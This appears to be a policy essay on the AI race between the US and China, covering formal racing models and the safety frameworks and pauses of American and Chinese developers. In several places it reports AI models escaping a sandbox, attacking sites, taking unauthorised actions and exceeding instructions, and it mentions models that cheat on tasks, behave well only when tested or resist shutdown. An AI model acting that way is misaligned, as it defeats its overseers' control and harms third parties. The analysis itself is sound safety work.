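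In the United States, an employee whose managers ignore a safety warning can go to the press or to Congress. In China, the safe course is to complain privately to higher officials, which works only if they want to know. Bypassing them is dangerous even when the warning is true. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading rumours after he warned colleagues in an online chat about the disease later named COVID-19. A private report could still bring faster action than a newspaper story if it reached an official with the power to shut the AI system down.

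Even a well-informed official would need an effective way to stop a dangerous AI. Switching off a company's servers would not stop copies running elsewhere, and Chinese developers release many of their leading systems as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Officials who want control would also need a way to detect an AI that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Researchers in both countries lack a reliable method for this, and the Party's experience of supervising the internet mostly concerns what people say.

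That experience could even mislead officials. Chinese regulators already require public chatbots to avoid forbidden political content, and Shih expects people to keep checking what AI systems produce, however well the systems are trained. A model can give the approved answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and still cheat on its programming tasks or resist being switched off. Learning to avoid certain subjects reveals little about what it will do when given a goal and access to other computers, but an official who saw it pass thousands of such checks might conclude that it was under control. This problem is separate from whether censorship teaches models to deceive.

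### Evidence that would support the view

The most convincing evidence for this view would be a case in which Beijing stopped or delayed the training of a leading model because developers could not control it, and accepted the loss of capability. Removing a chatbot for political offences would not count, nor would a delay that also helped the domestic chip industry. The view would also be stronger if the officials posted to AI companies had access to models before release, understood how they can fail, and could halt work without approval from someone whose career depended on the project. Another good sign would be an engineer being promoted for reporting a serious failure, although outsiders might never learn of it.

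Chip policy will be a more visible test of whether Chinese leaders are willing to slow down for safety. So far, Beijing has limited computing power from abroad while trying to produce as much as possible at home. If Chinese factories eventually make enough advanced chips to meet demand, the government will no longer have an industrial reason to hold its developers back. Restraint after that point would be much better evidence of concern for safety.

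## The view that racing matters more than who wins

Anyone who asks whether American or Chinese developers are more careful assumes that care helps and that each side will stay as careful as it is now while the two compete. Critics of an AI race doubt one of these assumptions. Some think that nobody knows how to align a superhuman AI, and that it therefore hardly matters which country wins. Others think precautions work, but expect developers to drop them if they fear a careless rival.

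### Nobody can align it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that today's methods do not produce AI that does what its operators intend. They say that learning how to do so would take a lot of trial and error, and that people would not survive the errors made with a superhuman system. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website, they compare AI engineers unfavourably with the operators at Chernobyl, who neglected their safety manual but did have one, for a reactor that physicists understood. They argue that nobody understands the inside of an AI system well enough to write such a manual. They conclude that it makes no difference whether good or bad people build superhuman AI first, because an AI does not simply pick up its preferences from the people closest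 to it.

Suppose developers in both countries had a 0.99 chance of producing misaligned AI. On the earlier scale, with an aligned American future at 100 and an aligned Chinese one at 70, an American victory would be worth 1 point and a Chinese victory 0.7, so it would matter little who won. But if a careful American developer could reduce its risk to 0.9 while a careless one stayed at 0.99, the careful developer's victory would be worth ten times as much. The argument therefore works only if the risk is high and care barely reduces it.

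Amodei rejects this view and denies that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, objects more modestly that they have not settled how hard alignment is or whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity. The failures of current systems cannot settle how hard alignment is either, since they are consistent with both a hard problem and an unsolvable one.

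Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes a position in between. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he doubts that researchers are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If he is right, one country's developers could still be safer than the other's, but neither would have time during a race to make the risk very small.

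Amodei's answer does not rescue racing. If the risk depends on how carefully developers work, then anything that makes them hurry will raise it.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how this could happen in a short mathematical model that later writers on AI races often return to. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions have no effect because only the first AI counts.

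The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, the skill gaps between teams are usually too big to close by taking more risks, but when it is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more capable one.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team that values a rival's aligned future at 70 out of 100 has an enmity of 0.3.

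The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it, and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it se. The total benefit is ε × se/µ.
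- Its AI becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. That costs it ε/n.

The benefit and cost are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, safety is 0.5 and disaster occurs half the time. If the enmity is halved, both teams choose complete safety.

In this equilibrium each team expects its rivals to be as safe as itself. If each team instead believes that its rivals' precautions slow them down just as much but are only a fraction k as effective, it values a rival's victory at only ks(1 − e). Its gain from winning then rises from se to s[1 − k(1 − e)], and the expression in square brackets replaces e in the formula. With an enmity of 0.3 and k = 0.75, each team races as if its enmity were 0.475, although it dislikes its rivals' values no more than before.

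The effect can be large. With two teams and µ = 0.5, safety falls from 0.83 to 0.53, and the chance of disaster rises from 0.17 to 0.47. Each team thinks the other is less competent, so they can't both be right, and they may be equally competent. A team that expects its rival to skimp on safety to go faster, rather than through incompetence, will cut its own precautions too. Some developers have written similar reasoning into competitor-dependent clauses, which let them relax their safeguards depending on what competitors do.

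Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to a rival's risk-taking in this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, safe development moved a player one step. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The results supported neither of the study's two preregistered hypotheses. People played no more safely when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

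The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Falling behind also seemed to matter, as the title suggests, but the effect was weaker and reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers found both patterns by exploring the data afterwards. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would hurt everyone, so the experiment is at best a rough guide to how governments or companies would behave.

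### More rivals and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions, because it will seldom win and so loses little by making a win more dangerous.

When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ, over the second team. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. For the second team, winning is then worth about s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. Overtaking is the better choice whenever se is greater than Δ, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/e. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, and a lead of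 0.1 allows only 0.2. This is the argument for a wide American lead in mathematical form, but halving the enmity raises the safety level as much as doubling the lead.

The formulas for the three cases are:

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster when µ is small | Chance of disaster otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
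| Their own | c/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], if µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)], if µ < e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

Setting µ to 2 gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
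| Their own | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Everyone's | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

In the model, more enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and more teams usually do too. The risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. It can be highest either when each team knows only its own capability or when every team's capability is public. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 0.67 when everyone's capability is public and 0.78 when each team knows only its own. Extra teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak team, which takes more risks, is then less likely to win.

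A contest between the United States and China has far more than two teams if each company counts as a team. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the same resources are split among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

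*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint payoff would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. The risk from racing would be 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four or five.

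Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so his model is not evidence that a real race would be that dangerous. It is useful for explaining why laboratories that knew of such a danger might race anyway. Each takes into account only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds but keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner, including better odds of leading the market. A laboratory that slowed down alone would achieve much less than the common rule would.

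Rivals can learn about a developer from its safety work. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and began helping defenders fix them. Competitors could infer from such a warning that Anthropic had a model good enough to find such flaws. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, shows how a warning can lead a competitor to invest in research sooner, even though it also confirms that the danger is real. The leading laboratories have the most to lose when rivals speed up, so they withhold warnings more often.

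According to Ding, voluntary warnings still lower the overall risk if a developer's only gain from them is protection against an accident that would hurt it too, because it will then warn only when that protection outweighs the extra racing. Outside rewards for reporting can upset this balance. Gan also finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and keep some of their research private.

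### When racing would pay

The two-term formula for the advantage of winning holds each side's risk fixed, so it cannot show whether a race is worthwhile. An invented example can show this, with the values kept at 100 for the home side's aligned future, 70 for the rival's and 0 for misaligned AI. Without a race, the rival has a 0.4 chance of winning, and the risk of misalignment is 0.2 if the home side wins and 0.3 if the rival wins. A home victory is then worth 80 and a rival victory 49, so the expected value is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 49 = 67.6.

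If the home side now races and the rival hurries in response, the rival's chance of winning falls to 0.2, but the risk of misaligned AI rises to 0.35 if the home side wins and 0.45 if the rival does. The expected value is 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 38.5 = 59.7. Halving the rival's chance of winning would have added 6.2 points if the risks had stayed the same, but the extra risk takes away 14.1.

The home side still prefers winning to losing, by 31 points without a race and 26.5 with one. Racing is a mistake in the example even though this preference holds throughout, and people who argue for racing often establish only the preference. At these risks, even certain victory would not justify racing, because a home victory is worth only 65.

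Racing would be the better choice if haste added less than about 0.066, rather than 0.15, to each side's risk. It would also be the better choice at the original risks for someone who valued the rival's aligned future below about 23.5. So a person who expects permanent totalitarian rule after a Chinese victory can accept every other number here and still want to race.

Racing may have a smaller effect on risk than this view suggests. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) acknowledge an argument that slowing down would also delay alignment research, since researchers need powerful systems to study and may need them as assistants. Rendall and colleagues, however, expect a race to divert people and money from safety research, make Chinese and American researchers less able to cooperate on it, and increase secrecy, which would leave the public less able to debate the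 risks.

Racing becomes the better choice for the home side if the rival will race regardless. Suppose that holding back alone raises the rival's chance of winning to 0.6, while the home side's risk stays at 0.2 and the rival's is 0.45. Holding back then has an expected value of 55.1, compared with 59.7 for racing. The home side should therefore race if it cannot prevent a race, though it still should not start one.

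Advocates of racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) instead call it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it can count on the other to show restraint too. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as the case for racing assumes, then racing would also raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the superintelligence.

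The right description depends on how likely disaster is and how bad it would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, compares racing with nobody building superintelligence. If a country would gain W from victory and lose D from disaster, racing against a country that has stopped is worse than stopping too once the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as victory is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. Above the threshold, neither country has a reason to break an agreement that the other is keeping, though it is difficult for each to make sure that the other is keeping it.

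Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to sprint is greatest when two states are almost level. They also describe a case in which the leader would rather pause, but the state behind races on because it sees a small chance to overtake. Some of the disagreement about racing is therefore about facts that nobody has established. Two governments that both want to avoid disaster may still fail to agree if one thinks the risk is 5% and the other 30%.

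### The price of precautions

If precautions cost almost nothing, developers would have little to gain by dropping them. The blogger Scott Alexander made this case in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He estimated METR's annual budget at $5 million and that of Apollo Research, another nonprofit that does such testing, at $15 million. Allowing for higher salaries, he supposed that a company such as OpenAI might spend $25 million on similar work. Training its next model, GPT-6, would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most about a thousandth to the cost.

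People at AI companies told Alexander that the true figure was nearer 1%, mostly because of complexity, staff and delay. He added perhaps another 1% for future rules such as outside audits. The United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, and a 2% loss would reduce that to about 9.8 times. He thought selling advanced chips to China would shrink the lead far more. He also thought some safety rules might protect the lead, because a data centre that an AI cannot hack its way out of is also harder for spies to hack into.

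This is a good answer to the claim that testing and disclosure rules would let China win the race. But it covers only the cost of running the test, and a test is useful mainly because it may find something wrong. If it does, the developer must retrain the model, confine it or withhold it until researchers understand the fault, while competitors continue their work. Extra money cannot make up for all of that delay.

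Alexander's own figures show that delaying training to fix a fault can shorten a developer's lead much more than giving up a little computing power. He equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of computing power, giving up 2% of that power shortens it by three to six days. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model in November 2026 was about seven to thirteen times as long. A developer that found a serious fault in each of several models could lose a lead of several months quite quickly, although one that was two years ahead could fix them all and still be ahead.

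Devoting more computing power to safety without slowing down also achieves less than it seems to. In one of Gan's calculations, every laboratory devotes 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, but the laboratories respond by devoting 75% of their computing power to capability research instead of 50%. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on speed. The accord provides for safety audits and leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes.

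If every developer slows down, none of them falls behind. Lifland thinks the American lead is far too short for the slowdown that safety requires. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would have the United States resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and then go as slowly as it could without losing.

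## What American and Chinese developers have promised

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework stating how much risk would be too much, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

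For misalignment, the promise about development matters more than the one about deployment. A misaligned model can do harm before release, while its developer is training it, testing it or using it for research. A company in either country that kept both promises would be less likely to lose control of an AI.

Neither side has kept its promises well. In 2025, no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, and compliance elsewhere was patchy. The leading American developers published frameworks but later softened them. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter control of AI, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development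 near dangerous thresholds.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a promise of this kind before the summit, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set out the precautions required at each level of model capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put those precautions in place before its models reached the next level. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if progress outruns safety.

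Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0, issued on 24 February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

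Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives a longer argument. It argues that the total risk from AI depends on every developer, so if a careful one stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. The careful one will also be unable to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

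A company has some reason to make its promise to stop depend on what competitors do. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's precautions matter, so a company that stops and then loses has protected nobody. But an unconditional promise to stop can also make a race less likely. In the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, competitors have less reason to hold back if a company's promise depends on what they do.

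Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks every developer should do. Its thresholds cover four kinds of capability:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- helping well-resourced teams to develop new ones
- carrying out sabotage, in the case of misaligned AI that people rely on heavily and trust with sensitive systems
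- automating research, above all research on AI itself

Cyberattacks have no threshold of their own.

The measures Anthropic recommends for developers differ most from its own plans when it comes to AI that can automate research. Anthropic thinks a developer with such an AI should make a strong case that hostile states and its own most privileged employees cannot misuse it, and that the AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own initiative. Its own plan is instead a list of projects. Anthropic will work on new defences against theft, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, examine its models' tendencies, and publish externally reviewed reports. These are serious measures, but Anthropic could complete them all and still be unable to show that its model was safe, and the plan does not oblige it to stop in that case.

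### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, which it describes in an appendix on competitors. These promises apply to "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if automated research has made AI progress twice as fast. By twice as fast, Anthropic means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power had been growing ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

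The appendix has three competitor-dependent clauses:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
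- **All its competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for its safety, Anthropic will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors". It will delay until it can.
- **One competitor has a better precaution.** If Anthropic could match it at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but "will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment".

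Neither promise to delay applies in a close race if even one competitor is careless. Suppose a Chinese developer is three months behind Anthropic and offers no evidence that its next model will be safe. Anthropic then has no secure lead and not all its competitors are careful, so it could continue without breaking its word, even if every other American company had an excellent case for safety. Yet people who worry about a narrow lead expect the greatest danger in a close race.

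Both promises also require good evidence about competitors, so they don't bind Anthropic when it is uncertain. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. In April 2026, it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to whoever is in charge at the time.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee responsible for carrying out the policy, normally decide whether the risk is acceptable. Careless competitors may free Anthropic from its promise to delay. But if the two officials rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the danger anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints board members. Anthropic must then explain publicly how its models and precautions compare with its competitors', and what it has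 done to warn the public and press for regulation.

### Other American frameworks

Other American companies also account for competitors in their frameworks, in different ways. The table gives the date of each framework version because companies revise them often. Anthropic, for example, revised the third version of its policy four times between April and July 2026.

| Developer and version | Main risks covered | Strongest step | Role of competitors |
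|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Delay development and deployment | Their progress and safety determine whether the delay applies |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Halt development | OpenAI may relax safeguards if another company lacks them |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, misaligned AI | Withhold release until a safety case is approved | Google may follow its framework only if others adopt similar ones |
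| Meta, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Stop development | Meta counts only dangers that its model would uniquely create |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it. One that reaches Critical, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help, also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of employees, makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide.

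On paper this promise is firmer than Anthropic's, because it applies whether or not OpenAI is ahead. But OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions should prevent OpenAI from dropping to the level of the least careful company, but not from moving partway there.

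Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the company publicly releases a model that could greatly accelerate AI research or uses one on a large scale internally. The rule on internal use makes the framework more relevant to misalignment. In its first framework, of May 2024, the company had also said it would pause development or deployment if a model was about to become dangerous before precautions were ready.

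Meta's 2025 framework did not cover loss of control, and xAI's August 2025 framework treated it largely as a matter of honesty. One of xAI's conditions for deploying a model was that it lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A model could meet that condition and still deceive people often.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused training, months after Anthropic dropped its promise to do so. OpenAI paused first, in July 2026, after disclosing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety.

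The framework may have contributed to this decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also cites preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Under the framework's April 2025 version, development should halt at that threshold. But the attack on Hugging Face had given OpenAI an urgent reason to stop anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the threshold influenced the decision.

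OpenAI paused training again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company's agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching American government websites. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again.

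Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks over the summer after two incidents, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions. The incidents came to light in late July, but Anthropic did not reveal the pause until around the start of September. A Chinese developer could presumably have paused for as long without outsiders hearing about it.

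On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it contains, tests and monitors its models. Reports later that month that OpenAI had suspended internal training probably refer to one of its earlier pauses. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) presents the document as an account of changes since July and reports that OpenAI "had paused" training and evaluation.

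In November, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model. Unlike the earlier pauses, this one did not follow an accident. Amodei said the delay was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (quoted in Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic wanted time to protect its technology from theft and make its models behave more reliably. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, it will extend the delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress, although smaller research projects are continuing.

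Anthropic also held back models it had already trained. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and restricted its own staff's use of one model while testing continued. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that the 14-day wait before a new model can be used to help improve its successors could grow longer. Amodei calls such measures "first steps towards voluntarily following" the legislation he proposes.

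Anthropic's competitor-dependent clauses did not require any of this. The company did not say that it had built a highly capable model, as its policy defines the term, or that it had a secure lead. It dropped a promise to pause and then paused twice anyway, so its written policy was a poor guide to its behaviour.

The pauses are better evidence of care than the frameworks, because a company gives something up when it pauses. They suggest that American developers will give up weeks of progress after a visible failure, and that one will do so without a failure. They do not show that either company would wait while a competitor overtook it. In a race towards superintelligence, a developer might have to wait like this to keep its AI under control.

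### From pledges to staged releases in China

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that closely resembled the Seoul ones. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, part of a government research institute, published the Chinese commitments. Companies repeated the pledges at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing the most severe risks. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek was notably absent the second time.

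Pledges like these provide little evidence about pR until a company explains how it will carry them out. The first detailed Chinese attempt to do so came from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research laboratory rather than a big commercial developer. In July 2025 it published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework sets "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines" that developers should not let a model cross. It covers risks close to misalignment, such as strategic deception by a model, as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

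The framework showed that Chinese researchers were thinking about the same dangers as American researchers, in similar terms. But it did not bind DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or any other company likely to build the decisive system. It was a laboratory's proposal for what developers should do, so it was more like Anthropic's recommendations for the industry than Anthropic's plan for itself.

In 2026 some Chinese companies began to limit access to their models or the help those models give. Concordia AI reported in September that Zhipu AI had given its GLM-5.3 model a staged release, and in October that Moonshot AI was curbing Kimi's help with cyberattacks. In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step, for instance by starting with selected users or its own online service. This is especially useful for an open-weight model, because the developer can correct faults found in the first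 stage but cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments, so its caution is at least in keeping with their spirit. The curbs on Kimi guard against misuse rather than misalignment.

### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks on 3 December 2026, which contains the most detailed promises by a leading Chinese company. The four risks it covers are cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The last of these directly addresses misaligned AI, which Meta's 2025 framework did not.

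According to Cheng (程, 2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek asks in turn, for each of the four, whether the model is capable of something dangerous, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. The company distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that is also inclined to, which matters a great deal for misalignment.

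The answer to the third question depends on how people access the model. When they use DeepSeek's website or its paid service for programmers, filters on the company's computers can block dangerous requests and answers. People who download the weights do not get those filters. According to Liu (刘, 2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek therefore assesses the two routes separately and turns the filters off when it tests any model it plans to release as open weights. Even these tests may understate the danger, because people who download a model can retrain it to answer requests it had learned to refuse.

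DeepSeek then assigns the model one of three levels in each area of risk:

- **L1:** The model is less capable in that area than the strongest existing open-weight model. If it passes the ordinary safety assessment, DeepSeek may offer it as a service and release its weights.
- **L2:** The model at least equals the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the frontier models that companies offer only through controlled services. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to the company's red lines, the points beyond which it considers a risk unacceptable. It must also apply its safeguards strictly, with preference for those that still work after release, and consider releasing the weights in stages.
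- **L3:** The model equals or exceeds the frontier models. DeepSeek may release its weights only if the analysis shows a margin of safety between the remaining risk and the red lines, and if it keeps an internal record of that margin.

A model could be L1 for biological weapons and L3 for cyberattacks. At L2 and L3, a new ethics committee must approve any release of weights. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee will have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They will come from DeepSeek's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts. Insiders will make the decisions, and some of them will presumably want the product to come out on time. The same is true at Anthropic, though it also has a trust that must sometimes consent.

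DeepSeek says it will not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. That is a real restriction for a company committed to open weights, but it covers only release. Neither Cheng nor Liu reports any promise to stop training a dangerous model or to restrict its use by DeepSeek's own staff. The model that escaped OpenAI's sandbox in July was unreleased, so a similar accident could happen at DeepSeek before the company had to decide whether to release the model.

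Outsiders will also struggle to judge how strictly DeepSeek applies the policy. The company says each model's documentation will summarise the test results and give reasons for releasing the model. But it keeps its record of the safety margin private, and Cheng notes that how to measure such a margin is an open question. Liu doubts more generally whether companies will keep voluntary promises that conflict with their commercial interests. In early December 2026 the policy was only days old, so DeepSeek had had little chance to show what it would do.

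### How competitors change DeepSeek's levels

Because DeepSeek compares its models with other companies' models, a model can move to a lower level without becoming any safer. Suppose that a test of skill at cyberattacks gives DeepSeek's newest model a score of 78, and that other companies' models improve over the following months:

| Month | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier models | DeepSeek's model | Level |
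|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 55 | 75 | 78 | L3 |
| May | 65 | 90 | 78 | L2 |
| October | 80 | 100 | 78 | L1 |

In January, DeepSeek may release its model's weights only if it can document a margin of safety. By May, closed models elsewhere have moved ahead, and DeepSeek needs only to get committee approval and meet the other L2 conditions. In October, another company releases open weights that score 80, and DeepSeek no longer needs the committee's approval or a red-line analysis, even though its model is as good at cyberattacks as it was in January.

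If open-weight models trail the frontier by six months, a model that matches today's frontier will drop to L1 in a little over six months.

If DeepSeek releases the model at L2 in May, that model becomes the strongest with open weights, and any later model that scores below 78 is L1. Other companies using the same rule could then also release such models with little scrutiny. A developer that follows the rule must still meet the L2 conditions to release a model that sets a new open-weight record, but a company with no policy can raise the record without meeting any conditions. The least careful developer can therefore weaken the checks on everyone else's models, a problem similar to the one Anthropic cited in abandoning its pause.

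This way of measuring risk makes some sense for misuse, because attackers who can already download a model that scores 80 gain little from one that scores 78. The same reasoning does not apply to loss of control. DeepSeek's model could still escape even if another company has a stronger one, and the weaker model could even be more likely to misbehave.

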